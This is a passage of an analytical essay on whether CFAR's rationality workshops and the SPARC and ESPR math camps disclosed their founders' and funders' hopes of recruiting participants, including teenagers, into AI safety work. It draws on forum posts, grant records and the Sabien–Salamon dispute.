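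In a footnote to her follow-up post of December 12, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, Salamon admitted that she had "goofed this up historically in several instances", most notably with Galef and Valentine Smith, who had joined in 2012 intending to create a cause-neutral organization. She thought that most such lapses come from poor planning, as when someone tells a friend that a project will be ready by Tuesday and then doesn't finish it. She expected to do better with a simpler and clearer mission.

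This footnote is stronger evidence than the recollections of 2022, because Salamon wrote it while she was still working with the people concerned, and it reflects badly on her. It is about what she owed her colleagues, but it also matters for participants, since cofounders who believed they were building a neutral organization would have described it that way in good faith. CFAR could therefore have given people an incomplete picture without anyone deciding to deceive them. It is harder to judge whether poor planning explains all of it, since Salamon was describing her own intentions, and six years later she remembered trying to keep control of the organization because of AI risk.

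Some donors had also thought CFAR was neutral. One commenter under the follow-up post expected to end a modest annual donation. Another had held back in earlier years because CFAR seemed biased in the causes it promoted. This commenter now refused to give "even 1 cent" but offered to fund a neutral replacement more generously. Others were pleased, including one who felt "a lot of relief" that CFAR would be open about its overall goals, which implies they had some doubt before.

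CFAR's history was in dispute within two weeks of the announcement. Zolayvar (2016), in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, stated that CFAR had been cause-neutral and had recently revised its mission to focus partly on AI safety. Salamon replied that she wanted a "wrong question button". When another participant asked whether she found the statement misleading as worded, she began by calling it hard to reply to. Zolayvar's statement fits what Galef and Smith had intended in 2012 and most of what CFAR told the public, but not Salamon's own motives or the specialized AI programs that CFAR had been running since 2015.

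### What changed in practice

The general workshops continued. In the discussion of the announcement, Salamon expected them to receive less direct attention but about as much development work as before. CFAR valued an independent community of people interested in rationality, she explained, and still depended on workshop fees for part of its budget. People who came for general training would therefore still help fund an organization devoted to AI safety, though after December 2016 they could find that out before they paid.

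Timelines Wiki lists eight main CFAR workshops in 2017, twice as many as in 2015, but has no figure for 2016. It also lists a workshop for MIRI's researchers in November 2017. So CFAR added work on AI safety without giving up its general program.

The leadership changed more. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* records that Galef was president until 2016, when Salamon took over. CFAR's staff page, in a copy archived on December 14, 2016 and cited by Timelines Wiki, already lists Galef under a separate venture called Convergence. A few days earlier, Salamon had described Convergence as a small spinoff for conversations between effective altruists and people in fields such as technology and academia. CFAR would oversee it for the time being, but it would "not have opinions on AI". Galef, a cofounder who had joined to build a neutral organization, thus moved to a neutral project within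 days of the change. The timing suggests a connection, but Galef may have had other reasons.

Keys's study had concentrated on participants' own lives, but in January 2017, according to Timelines Wiki, CFAR published case studies of its impact on existential risk. They covered MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Arbital, an online discussion platform. Readers could tell from them that CFAR now cared most about its effect on existential risk. From 2018, CFAR also helped run workshops with MIRI that were openly about AI risk.

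CFAR could still teach its general material without mentioning AI. At EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, a speaker introduced CFAR as an attempt "to make rationality be a thing" and described its teaching as a large set of techniques, each for a particular problem. Double crux, for example, was meant to help people who disagree about an intellectual question. That audience had probably heard of AI risk already. But until the pandemic interrupted the workshops in 2020, a person who came to an ordinary workshop on a friend's recommendation could have heard much the same introduction without ever having seen the mission statement.

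## What did the math camps tell their students about AI?

SPARC described itself to applicants as a camp about mathematics and clear thinking. Its organizers and funders also hoped it would help reduce AI risk. They said so publicly, but on forums and grant pages that few teenagers were likely to read. ESPR, the European camp, has been somewhat more open with applicants.

### What applicants could read

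"On paper SPARC seems like a math or CS camp," Chen wrote while applications for 2016 were open. He listed twelve things he had learned there, such as using game theory to explain the price of college, spending money to save time, and writing more. None of them is about AI, so AI risk was probably a small part of the camp from 2013 to 2015, when he was there. But he listed only what had stayed with him, and he noted that other students had learned things he hadn't.

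In his public notice about the 2013 curriculum, Critch mentioned machine learning only as one of several mathematical tools for thinking about large decisions. He also wanted students to notice biases in how they chose a career, and to practice the social skills they would need on "teams that will work on important problems", though he did not name the problems.

Readers of LessWrong could learn more. *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!*, a post for prospective applicants, disclosed that the camp originated in an interest in AI alignment and effective altruism. But the post was written by a former student, and it reached teenagers who already read a forum where AI risk was a standard topic.

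Other applicants heard of the camps from people who had no part in running them. *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)*, a listing on the website of Homerton College, Cambridge, describes the program as a camp on mathematics and computer science, with subjects "from game theory to cryptography to cognitive science to AI". Current Cambridge students who had attended the camp recommended it.

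### What organizers told their own community

In June 2012, two months before the first camp, MIRI published *Reaching young math/compsci talent* in a series called "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction". The post listed SPARC as one such purchase, at roughly $30,000. MIRI wanted young mathematicians because it thought they were better at inventing new mathematics, had not yet settled into careers, and were more open to "radical ideas like AI risk".

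The post also said that SPARC would have no classes on existential risk. MIRI expected the camp to "attract young talent toward efficient altruism in general", using an early name for effective altruism. A reader asked why SPARC should work better than established math camps such as Ross and PROMYS. The reply was that those camps taught different things and "don't put these young students into contact with us". So part of the camp's value to MIRI was meeting the students, whatever the classes covered.

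A companion post, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, sets out what MIRI hoped to do with such people. It wanted a team that could design safe AI, and it thought that almost nobody on Earth yet had all the necessary qualities. Its rough plan had five steps:

1. Find people with enough mathematical ability, at about the level of a medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
2. Train them on AI risk and rationality.
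3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined of these.
5. Try them out for three months and keep the best.

SPARC fits the first step and the rationality half of the second. One commenter warned that high school students would need another five to ten years of study before they could do even basic research. The person who replied agreed but didn't see this as a problem, since in the meantime "you can get them interested in rationality and x-risk".

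Another commenter saw a conflict in the plan. They argued that a highly rational person would probably consider AI risk the best thing to work on but would remain quite uncertain and ready to change their mind. If so, an organization that selects for deep commitment may turn away some of the best reasoners.

Someone who had helped choose SPARC's students gave different reasons for recruiting through math contests. The commenter said that good contest results are an early sign of general intelligence that is rarely wrong, that the instructors knew the contest community and had credibility there, and that this community "could actually benefit from exposure to (something like) rationality". The last reason puts the students' own benefit first, whereas MIRI's two posts were about the benefit to AI safety. So those posts are good evidence of what MIRI wanted from SPARC but weaker evidence of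 what each instructor wanted.

### What the funders paid for

The Future of Life Institute recommended $88,050 for SPARC in 2015 (Future of Life Institute, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 2015). According to the proposal's summary, reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (2016), the effect of AI on society depends partly on who the researchers are, so the next generation should be "thoughtful, intelligent, safety-conscious individuals". The camp would emphasize AI, overcoming cognitive biases, and choosing a career that does a lot of good, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration".

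The proposal, written by the camp's own organizers, connects SPARC's teaching to careers in AI safety more directly than any other document. Applicants who read Critch's notice for 2013 would have learned that the camp dealt with bias in choosing a career, but not that the organizers had a particular career in mind. The organizers were seeking money from a program for AI safety research, so they had a reason to stress the camp's connection to AI safety.

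In his slides for the same institute, Christiano gave a milder version. He argued that the camp could identify high school students with a significant chance of becoming top researchers, and that more thoughtful researchers would make technology more beneficial. On this argument, the camp can succeed even if its students don't join AI safety, because some of them will build AI anyway and the camp tries to improve their judgment before they start. This resembles the improvement version of the indirect route, applied to people who have not yet entered the field.

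In May 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $304,000 over two years for SPARC, more per year than the camp's whole 2015 budget of about $90,000. In *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016), Open Philanthropy wrote that it was "especially interested" in the possibility that students would become more aware of effective altruism and of issues important to that community, including the risks of advanced AI. It thought a stronger camp could get exceptionally gifted young mathematicians interested in "causes we are likely to support".

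Open Philanthropy admitted that it could not easily judge the camp's impact because the students were so young, and that it was relying largely on its good opinion of the instructors. SPARC's staff reviewed the page before publication, so they knew what their largest known funder hoped for, but they may not all have shared that hope.

The later grants had similar aims. In Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality*, the funder expected ESPR to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact". In Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* (2022), the funder believed SPARC could encourage students to work on projects related to effective altruism and "global catastrophic risk reduction". Instead of "global catastrophic risk reduction", Good Ventures' page about the same grant, *Center for Applied Rationality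 — SPARC (2022)* (2022), uses "longtermism", the view that the long-term future matters greatly to what people should do now.

| Date | Camp | Recommended by Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | SPARC | $304,000 |
| 2016 | EuroSPARC pilot | $120,000 |
| 2017 | ESPR | $340,000 |
| 2018 | SPARC | $560,000 |
| About 2019 | ESPR | $510,000 |
| 2022 | SPARC | $700,000 |
| Probably after July 2022 | ESPR | $4,715,000 |

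These grants total about $7.2 million, nearly two-thirds of it from the last one, which also paid for an alumni residency in London. Open Philanthropy placed both of its last two ESPR grants in its program for "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". A parent or student who had read only about game theory and cryptography would have had to look up the camp's funding to learn of this aim.

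### How much of the curriculum concerned AI

AI took up more of SPARC's program after 2015, as the following descriptions indicate.

| Year | AI in SPARC's program | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No classes on existential risk planned | MIRI's post on young talent |
| 2013 | Basic machine learning, as a mathematical tool | Critch |
| 2015 | Many classes on AI and related technical areas proposed, two of them on AI's effects on society | The grant proposal |
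| 2016 and 2017 | More than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk | A 2018 profile of SPARC |
| 2026 | Several AI safety classes | SPARC's appeal to donors |

Christiano's slides fit this pattern. He wrote that "this year" the camp had added explicit discussion of the effects and ethics of AI. He probably meant the summer of 2015 or one soon after, since the institute's grant dates from 2015. Chen's 2018 warning that SPARC had changed direction since he worked there also fits, although he didn't describe the new direction.

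Christiano counted 30 hours of class, which is 24 classes if each takes 75 minutes, the interval between morning classes on ESPR's timetable. By this rough estimate, two classes on AI's effects on society would be about 8% of the total. Ten classes over the summers of 2016 and 2017 would be about five per summer, or 21%, but some of those were technical lessons that may not have mentioned risk.

*Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018) names six of the classes. Steinhardt taught "Machine Learning" and "Tensorflow", a software library for building neural networks. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, taught "Optimization". Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding", and Michael Webb taught "Long-Term Thinking on AI and Automization". Judging by their titles, three were technical and three were about the future or how to improve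 it.

Yan Zhang, SPARC's director, told Davey that there were many conversations about effective altruism at the camp, "but we don't push the students to become EA". Davey adds that the instructors did not push students toward AI either, but encouraged them to do good in any field. Some of what SPARC did supports Zhang's account, such as making half of all classes optional in 2017, which let students skip some subjects they didn't care for.

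Counting classes understates how much students heard about AI, though. The founders thought conversations after class often had more effect than the classes, and they made time for group discussions and one-on-one talks. A student who skipped every lesson on AI could still spend an evening talking about it with an instructor who worked on AI safety.

It is harder to establish whether students also heard a good case against worrying about AI. None of the six titles suggests one. Davey lists academia, Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, Dropbox and Quora among the places guest speakers came from, but he doesn't mention anyone invited to argue that AI risk is exaggerated. Thirty argumentative teenagers will have raised objections themselves, but that is different from hearing the objections from an adult who believes them and has had years to work them out.

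ESPR teaches students to resist persuasion. The example day on its website includes "Defense against the dark arts", a class on noticing when a skilled speaker gets people to do things that reasoning could not have convinced them to do. The instructors' example is a car salesperson who claims that a deal ends today. Another class covers how people mislead with statistics without telling outright falsehoods. An alert student could apply both lessons to a talk about AI risk.

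### What the camps disclose in 2026

*Quantitative rigor meets personal growth*, SPARC's home page for its 2026 camp, advertises advanced classes "from causal modeling to cognitive science" and the chance to meet academics, chief executives and philanthropists. The page doesn't mention AI, and neither did the 2024 version, which had almost the same text.

SPARC's appeal to donors on Manifund has a different emphasis. It lists four skills that SPARC stresses alongside mathematics and science: estimation, causal inference, agency, and "AI literacy (more safety oriented)". SPARC's AI safety teachers have worked at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and BlueDot, which runs courses on the subject. Guests have come from Anthropic. The appeal also describes classes on financial markets, topology and type theory, so AI is one subject among several.

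The difference could arise without SPARC intending to hide anything from students. Home pages are short, and many donors on Manifund care about AI safety, so SPARC may be emphasizing AI for donors rather than downplaying it for teenagers. Still, SPARC could tell applicants that the camp teaches AI safety by adding one phrase that already appears in its text for donors.

ESPR discloses more. Its 2026 home page lists "AI evaluation" among six subjects, while the FAQ and the organizers' LessWrong notice, *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*, list just "AI". The wording used to be more specific. ESPR (2021), a catalog summary of the camp's website, lists "AI safety" instead, as does *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo*. The summary also names existential risk researcher Shahar Avin as a past speaker, while the 2026 FAQ names "grand futures researcher" Anders Sandberg.

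An applicant in 2026 therefore learns that the camp covers AI but sees less indication that it may cover AI's dangers. The lessons may have changed along with the label, since evaluating AI systems can mean testing their usefulness or their dangers. The example day has no session on AI. Davey called ESPR "explicitly focused on AI risk" in 2018, which is hard to reconcile with ESPR's own lists, all of which include AI as one of several subjects.

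Applicants can also find clues in ESPR's staff biographies, which describe one instructor who helps run a research program on making AI systems beneficial and another who studies value learning, or how an AI system could learn what people want. The FAQ names Carina Initiatives, not Open Philanthropy, as the funder.

Two related programs have been more direct about AI. FABRIC's Program on AI and Reasoning, which shares an application form with ESPR, offers to teach how current AI systems work and how they relate to mathematical theories of the human mind. The Cambridge Summer Programme in Applied Reasoning (CaSPAR) was a one-week workshop for mathematically talented Cambridge undergraduates. CaSPAR's *An intensive week-long workshop in applied reasoning for mathematicians* (2021) lists "artificial intelligence alignment" as part of the curriculum, according to a catalog summary.

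### Harry Potter for olympiad medalists

A book was a cheaper way to reach the same students. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a long novel by Yudkowsky in which Harry investigates magic with the scientific method. In 2012, *Reaching young math/compsci talent* called it one of MIRI's best tools for reaching young mathematicians, because a surprisingly large share of people in mathematics and computer science departments had read it. MIRI planned to print the first few chapters cheaply in Taiwan and distribute them to leading departments.

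MIRI also planned to send bright students *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays from Oxford University Press. One commenter feared that unsolicited books would look like spam from cranks. Another said he would have been happy to get one as a teenager. He wrote that the sender's "hidden agenda" would be to get him thinking about global catastrophic risks, which he considered reasonable and "much less creepy than receiving a Bible". That defense works better for a book with its subject in the title than for a novel about a boy wizard.

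Seven years later, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, took up the idea. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision* (2019) lists $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of the novel to winners of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. The listed grants total $923,150, but the official record, Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), gives a total of $875,150. The $48,000 difference is larger than the grant for the books, so we can't tell from the recommendation alone whether the fund paid for them.

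A critic in the discussion that followed thought the fund was claiming that the novel would encourage medalists to join the effective altruism community and teach them important reasoning skills, and wanted much better evidence for both claims. The book might do some good, but nobody had shown that $28,000 worth of copies was the best way to interest medalists in the long-term future, or even better than giving them something else.

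A defender of the grant rejected the first claim, replying that the grant should not aim to recruit medalists into the community. That leaves the second claim, which has less support for a novel than for workshops. In the debiasing experiments, games with practice and personal feedback worked better than a video, and a novel offers neither practice nor feedback. But a novel puts much less pressure on a teenager than ten days with enthusiastic instructors, because the reader can stop at any time.

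### Students who went on to build AI

A student who becomes convinced that AI will transform the world may decide to help build it. MIRI saw this danger in 2012, when *Building toward a Friendly AI team* required deep commitment to reducing AI risk, partly because less committed people might accept "offers from hedge funds or Google" and take dangerous knowledge with them. SPARC now introduces students to both hedge funds and AI companies, with guests from Citadel and Anthropic. Quantitative trading firms have given it $120,000, though it would prefer not to depend on them alone.

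The camps describe their alumni's work only in general terms. According to its FAQ, ESPR has almost 400 alumni who, among other things, compose music, found startups, research AI and prove new theorems. "Researching AI" could mean making it safer or more powerful. Davey reports that a few "AI-oriented" SPARC alumni founded AlphaSheets, which made a programmable spreadsheet for finance. SPARC itself boasts of alumni who founded companies with high valuations.

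Alexandr Wang, a cofounder of Scale AI, would be the most striking case if he attended SPARC, but this is unconfirmed. *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble to keep* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Meta had chosen him to lead a new laboratory devoted to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Oninvest's *A man who knows how to make friends* reports that Wang went to math camps but doesn't name them. It attributes his choice of field to pay, since machine learning engineers were starting to earn much more than other programmers in Silicon Valley.

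Wherever Wang learned about the danger, his career shows that a person can take it seriously and still build AI. TIME notes that in March 2025 he co-wrote a policy paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, in which they warned that superintelligent AI "would amount to the most precarious technological development since the nuclear bomb". Three months later, news broke that he was moving to Meta.

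On Christiano's argument, alumni who build AI can still count as a success if they are more careful than the people who would otherwise have done the work. Suppose a camp leads ten students into AI who would have become pure mathematicians. Four work on safety, and each lowers the risk by one unit. Six build AI, and each raises the risk by h units by speeding up development but lowers it by c units by being careful. The camp then reduces the risk by

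4 − 6(h − c)

units in total. If the six only take jobs that equally able people would have filled, h is close to zero and the camp does good. If they add to the number of first-rate builders and h exceeds c by more than two-thirds of a unit, the camp makes the danger worse.

Nobody has measured h or c, but a funder could at least have asked how many alumni were on each side. Open Philanthropy published five questions it planned to follow up on after its 2016 grant. They were about the new logistics manager and the camp's corporate fundraising, and none was about what the students went on to do.

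## Is it a bait-and-switch?

In a retail bait-and-switch, a shop advertises something it doesn't want to sell, such as a cheap sewing machine, then finds fault with it when customers arrive and steers them to an expensive one. The US Federal Trade Commission, in its *Guides Against Bait Advertising*, calls this an "alluring but insincere offer". The charge fails in this literal sense because CFAR and the camps wanted to teach applied rationality and did. Their critics usually mean that organizers delivered the advertised course but kept quiet about also hoping to move some participants toward AI safety.

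This version of the charge has four parts, and it needs all of them:

1. The organizers make an offer.
2. They have a different aim, which the offer does not mention.
3. Some people would have chosen differently if they had known about the aim.
4. Those people bear a cost, such as money, time, an unwanted association, or pressure on their beliefs that they had not agreed to.

A driving school that doesn't mention its owner's politics omits something, but few pupils would care. Someone who would have stayed away from a workshop had they known its purpose may still be better off for going, so a critic has to show separately that attending harmed them. The table applies the four parts to CFAR's workshops before and after CFAR declared its focus on AI safety, and to SPARC, which has published its purpose where applicants would rarely look.

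| | Workshops, mid-2012 to late 2016 | Workshops after December 2016 | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Better habits and decisions | Much the same | Mathematics and clear thinking |
| Different aim | Yes, for Salamon and most donors, but not for all staff | Yes, but stated on the website | Yes, for funders and some organizers |
| Omission that mattered | Yes, for some participants and donors | Only for people who missed the statement | Probably for some, but nobody has checked |
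| Cost | Fees, donations, unwanted association, less attention | The same kinds, for fewer people | No fee, but possible influence on a career |

### The workshops before December 2016

The clearest evidence of a different aim comes from Salamon herself, who wrote in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) that a large majority of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, other AI safety efforts, or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. She had been frightened about AI "all the time" and tried to put this aside at workshops, but she was also there to "make progress" on the problem.

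Because of her fear, she mostly judged which guests were worth her attention and worth inviting back by whether they might do good AI safety work, donate, organize alumni or spread the group's culture. Leah Libresco, who taught at CFAR around 2013 for other reasons, later described this kind of thinking as putting thoughtful, driven people into a workshop and getting "x-risk-pilled possible researchers" out.

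The omission mattered to at least one participant, the one who attended in May 2016 partly because CFAR "at least pretends to be separate" from MIRI. They felt "super uncomfortable" about any social association with AI safety, and the reaction they most feared when they mentioned rationalists was "oh, the basilisk people?" The basilisk is a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. After the announcement that December, they were an alum of an organization devoted to AI safety. But "at least pretends" suggests that they already doubted the separation, so CFAR had not completely misled them.

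By Salamon's account, a participant with no talent for AI research, no money to donate and no wish to organize alumni would probably have received less of her attention than a promising mathematician in the same class. Both might have paid the full $3,900, and neither would have known how she was ranking them.

Donors have a stronger complaint than participants in one respect, because they get no lessons for their money. The donor in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* who stopped giving once CFAR had "come out of the closet" had been suspicious from the start, which limited the loss. A more trusting donor might have given a lot to support a neutral organization. But most of CFAR's donors were paying for help with AI risk. CFAR could satisfy both groups only if its recruiting didn't affect its classes or its choice of participants, but Salamon says AI risk influenced whom she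 admitted.

The charge is therefore true for some participants and donors in these years. But CFAR as a whole didn't necessarily set out to deceive them, since Galef and Smith sincerely meant it to be neutral.

### After the announcement

The bait-and-switch charge is much weaker for workshops held after CFAR put its purpose on its website, because people could read about it before paying. The charge still applies to participants who never saw the statement or couldn't follow its jargon, which readers of *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* complained about.

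In its 2025 announcement of new workshops, CFAR is frank about many of their drawbacks. It tells people with a history of mania or psychosis that it is probably best not to come, and warns that a workshop can disrupt a productive stretch of work. But the announcement mentions AI risk only in a footnote, where Salamon says she had come to doubt some of her earlier efforts, including recruiting for MIRI.

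One commenter, who knew many of the staff cared about AI, asked whether they had values for the workshops that they would not let concern about AI override. Salamon wrote elsewhere in the discussion that she no longer approached the workshops in "emergency mode" about AI risk. If her aim has changed as much as she says, she has less to disclose than she did in 2013. But applicants who know her history may still wonder about her aim, and she could explain it in the main text.

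### SPARC's published purpose

SPARC's organizers described their hopes for AI safety on a forum and in a grant proposal, and their funder did so on its grant pages. Publishing these hopes is evidence against a plan to deceive, and it lets journalists and parents check what the funders wanted. But a sixteen-year-old who had read only the camp's home page might not have known about those hopes when applying.

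SPARC could find out how much the omission matters to applicants by adding a sentence to its home page: "Some of our founders and funders hope that students will go on to work on AI safety." The addition would do the camp little harm if almost everyone still applied, while many applicants dropping out would suggest that the omission had mattered to them. Some might leave because they misunderstood the sentence, but the camp could explain it.

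The possible harm to a student is harder to assess. The camp charges nothing, and ten days of mathematics with able classmates is a good offer even for a student who ignores everything about AI. But a teenager has usually had less practice than an adult at noticing when an admired teacher wants something from them, and the decision at stake may be a career. Parents in many families help make that decision, and they might also want to know that the organizers hope some students will go into AI safety. So SPARC's omission could matter more than CFAR's did, even though SPARC took no fee and published more about its purpose.

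### What the defenders say

Some of CFAR's defenders answer that participants got the skills they came for. Libresco's description of her classes supports them, and Salamon reports that a large portion of participants said they were quite glad they had come, even years later. This answers the literal charge of bait-and-switch well, although the evidence that the workshops improved anyone's reasoning is weak. It doesn't address the omission. If an army ran a civilian first-aid course to find future medics, some pupils would want to know about the recruiting even though the lessons might be excellent.

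A lawyer working on homelessness who had attended the 2011 minicamp complained about the results instead. He believed that rationality training could help awkward young engineers build a satisfying social life and become 10% to 20% more productive. But he had also expected "rationalist tycoons, rationalist Olympians", professors and mayors, and was very disappointed. He told Salamon that he appreciated her transparency but that it would not be enough on its own. CFAR's announcement could not have resolved his complaint, because an organization can be completely honest about its purpose and still let its students down.

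CFAR's largest group of donors wanted recruits or other help with AI risk, which gave the organization a financial interest in what some participants did next. This weakens another defense, that every teacher has views. Nobody expects a course catalog to mention which party an economics lecturer votes for, but the lecturer's department doesn't depend on donations from people who want students to join that party. CFAR's position was closer to that of a financial adviser who earns a commission, which customers want to know about even if the adviser sincerely believes in the product.

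Owen Cotton-Barratt, an effective altruist, argued in a comment on Salamon's follow-up post that hiding such views would be worse. He called it "clearly a bad idea" for staff to pretend to have no viewpoints, or for an organization to conceal its own. But he wanted CFAR to take positions only where it needed them, and he was still unsure whether AI safety and general rationality belonged in separate organizations. Earlier, he had worried that outsiders would suspect an underlying agenda in any general course that an AI safety organization taught, even if the teachers had none.

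His argument is a good defense of the 2016 announcement, but it is also a criticism of CFAR's earlier practice. If hiding a view is worse than stating it, CFAR should have stated its interest in AI safety on the workshop page in 2013.

Effective altruists have had a similar dispute about their own programs. *The soul of EA is in trouble* discusses the claim that focusing more openly on AI is more honest, because career changes into AI had always been the main measure of success for the movement's community-building programs. One reply was that this begs the question, because organizers had genuinely wanted people to do the most good, whatever that turned out to be, and so cared how participants reached their decisions. Earlier participants have grounds for complaint if the claim is right, but if the reply is right, the new openness describes a new aim and the earlier programs were more neutral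 than the claim implies. CFAR's staff held both kinds of view at once, which is one reason people still disagree about its early years.

People who already worked on AI risk had their own reason to prefer openness. One supporter of the new focus argued that people can plan together more easily when everyone knows the others are committed to the same goal. If CFAR kept presenting itself as roughly neutral, no one could safely assume this about the people they met there.

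### The promises of 2016

Salamon's follow-up post also made three promises about how CFAR would treat people who did not share its focus.

Salamon promised that CFAR would include all the information participants themselves would want to know, even if the staff thought some of it misleading or expected it to lead people to the "wrong" conclusions. For example, a workshop that discussed AI risk today would have to mention the superforecasters' low estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, even if every instructor thought it far too low. The promise also covers information about CFAR. Participants would want to know that an instructor was ranking people by their usefulness to AI safety, so if Salamon kept doing that after 2016, she was breaking her promise. In her later account, she doesn't say when she stopped.

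She also promised to introduce participants to skilled thinkers they would want to talk to, whatever those thinkers believed, and to let participants develop their own values and arguments. Outsiders could easily check the first promise by looking at who came to speak.

The last promise was to treat students as they would wish to be treated. Salamon wrote of cooperating with each student's "extrapolated volition", meaning roughly what a person would want if they knew more and had thought longer. A teacher who is sure about AI risk could use this idea alone to justify almost any pressure, since they will tend to assume that any student who thought longer would agree. Salamon therefore added that the relevant wishes were the ones students would have from their initial vantage point and with their initial values. Under that condition, a teacher can't justify the pressure by pointing to students'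 later approval. A person whom a workshop has won over to AI safety will probably be glad that it did, but that doesn't show they would have agreed beforehand.

Salamon drew from this promise the rule that CFAR should do nothing that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known", where "algorithm" means the general policy that produces an action. Philosophers call such a rule a publicity test. Kant proposed one for politics in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he argued that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing it would defeat it. Henry Sidgwick took the opposite position in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), arguing that a utilitarian might sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. Salamon's rule commits CFAR to Kant's position, though someone who believes that human extinction is at stake may find Sidgwick's attractive.

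The rule applies to the policy, not to every detail. Instructors may hide the answer to a puzzle until students have tried it, since the exercise would work less well if everyone knew the answer. But they can announce in advance that some exercises contain surprises without making those exercises less effective.

The rule is demanding enough to exclude one version of a plan that CFAR's own supporters had suggested, which was to stay cause-neutral so that people wary of AI safety would still come. In that version, CFAR keeps its aim but leaves it out of the description. It fails the test because wary readers would stay away if the application form said, "We don't mention AI here because people like you might stay away."

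In another version, CFAR really becomes neutral. It admits people without regard to their usefulness for AI safety, teaches them whatever helps them most, and accepts that many will never care about AI. It could publish this policy too, and add that it hopes a few will take up the cause on their own. Some readers might doubt the promise, but the plan doesn't depend on their ignorance, so this version passes. The supporters' short suggestion, as Salamon reported it, fits either version.

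Organizers can't easily defend their silence about AI as harmless. Suppose 100 people would come to a workshop if the organizer didn't mention AI, and 15 of them would stay away if the organizer did. Silence raises attendance only by those 15, who are also the people to whom the omission matters. An organizer therefore can't argue both that silence brings in many wary people and that hardly anyone would mind.

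A commenter in *CFAR should explicitly focus on AI safety* proposed a plan that fails the test more plainly. The commenter thought an AI focus was worth trying and that the main risk was to CFAR's brand. If the focus proved toxic, the same people could start a new program under another name, and the public "may not remember or care" who they were. This plan relied partly on people forgetting, whereas a new name is harmless if the founders say where they came from.

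Salamon later described a habit that the rule should have ended. She used to feel obliged to claim that CFAR ran its programs in the best possible way. When someone publicly suggested an improvement, she thought she had to adopt it, refute it, or keep such criticism from coming up again, for instance by withholding information about how CFAR worked. She did not say how often she withheld information. By 2025 she wanted outsiders to see enough detail to criticize CFAR's plans and tell her what she was missing.

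### The dispute between Sabien and Salamon

Duncan Sabien worked at CFAR for three years, until 2019. In comments on the 2025 announcement, he strongly advised his friends and family not to attend the new workshops. He wrote that he had directly observed that some staff did not reliably have participants' best interests at heart. He said they had various agendas, "often not made explicit", that could push those interests to second or third place or lower, and that AI was only one of these agendas.

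Sabien thought that more than 95% of participants had no such problem. He worried about the few whom a staff member might find useful and might manipulate without telling them. He also argued that workshops make participants unusually vulnerable, because they spend days in an isolated house reconsidering their goals and values with higher-status instructors.

Salamon denied that this described her or her colleagues. She wrote that she had always felt a duty of care toward participants, and that when an agenda of hers, such as AI safety recruiting, was relevant to her dealings with someone, she "generally shared it with them". The mistakes she had been trying to correct since 2020 were about how groups come to think alike. She did not believe she or other staff had failed in basic honesty, kindness or respect for confidences.

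A former colleague said that Salamon's reply broadly matched their own experience of working with her. Their main example was AIRCS, a workshop series that openly recruited for MIRI. About a quarter of the program was "circling", a group exercise in which people talk about what they feel and notice in one another's company. Staff might spend several days in deeply personal conversation with someone and then decide fairly quickly, in a meeting, to reject them. The colleague admitted that this could feel callous, but knew of no case in which staff had exploited or mistreated a participant, and asked to hear of any. AIRCS participants knew that they were in a long job interview, so the example is weak evidence about hidden agendas, but it does show that recruiting can strain a teacher's relationship with participants even when it is done openly.

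Sabien gave no details in public. He said he did not want to damage the community needlessly and was being as specific as he could under constraints he wished he did not have. One reader asked him to describe what he had seen, so that others could decide whether it was serious and the staff could respond. The reader feared that without details, an "unanswerable miasma" would hang over CFAR forever. Another commenter wrote that Sabien had been very unhappy with his treatment as an employee. That might have affected his judgment, but an employee also sees things that participants do not.

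Good reviews from alumni cannot settle the question, as Sabien pointed out. If staff had mistreated 5% of participants, the most his estimate allows, a random group of ten alumni would still include no victims about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). An investigator would need to choose 59 alumni at random before the chance of finding no victims fell below 5%. Participants who had been skillfully manipulated by an instructor also might not know it, and would give the workshop a good review.

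Salamon's year-end post, published after this exchange, makes part of the disagreement look smaller. She wrote that she and some of her colleagues had tried to do something "to" their guests, but that many guests had come wanting CFAR to make them more rational and so better effective altruists. After the first new workshop, one instructor told her that they had liked the participants for the first time "instead of feeling at war". Salamon could have told a promising mathematician that she hoped to recruit him, as she says she generally did, without telling the person beside him that she found that person less interesting. So Sabien may be right that some staff put other goals ahead of participants' interests, and Salamon may be right that she usually disclosed her recruiting. The more serious suggestion, that some staff manipulated or exploited people, remains an allegation by a well-placed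 witness, and no details are public.

### Does disclosure help?

Salamon's defense relies partly on disclosure. Another commenter objected that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually just as biased as people who don't, even though others find them more trustworthy. Salamon agreed that disclosing a conflict does not make a person neutral.

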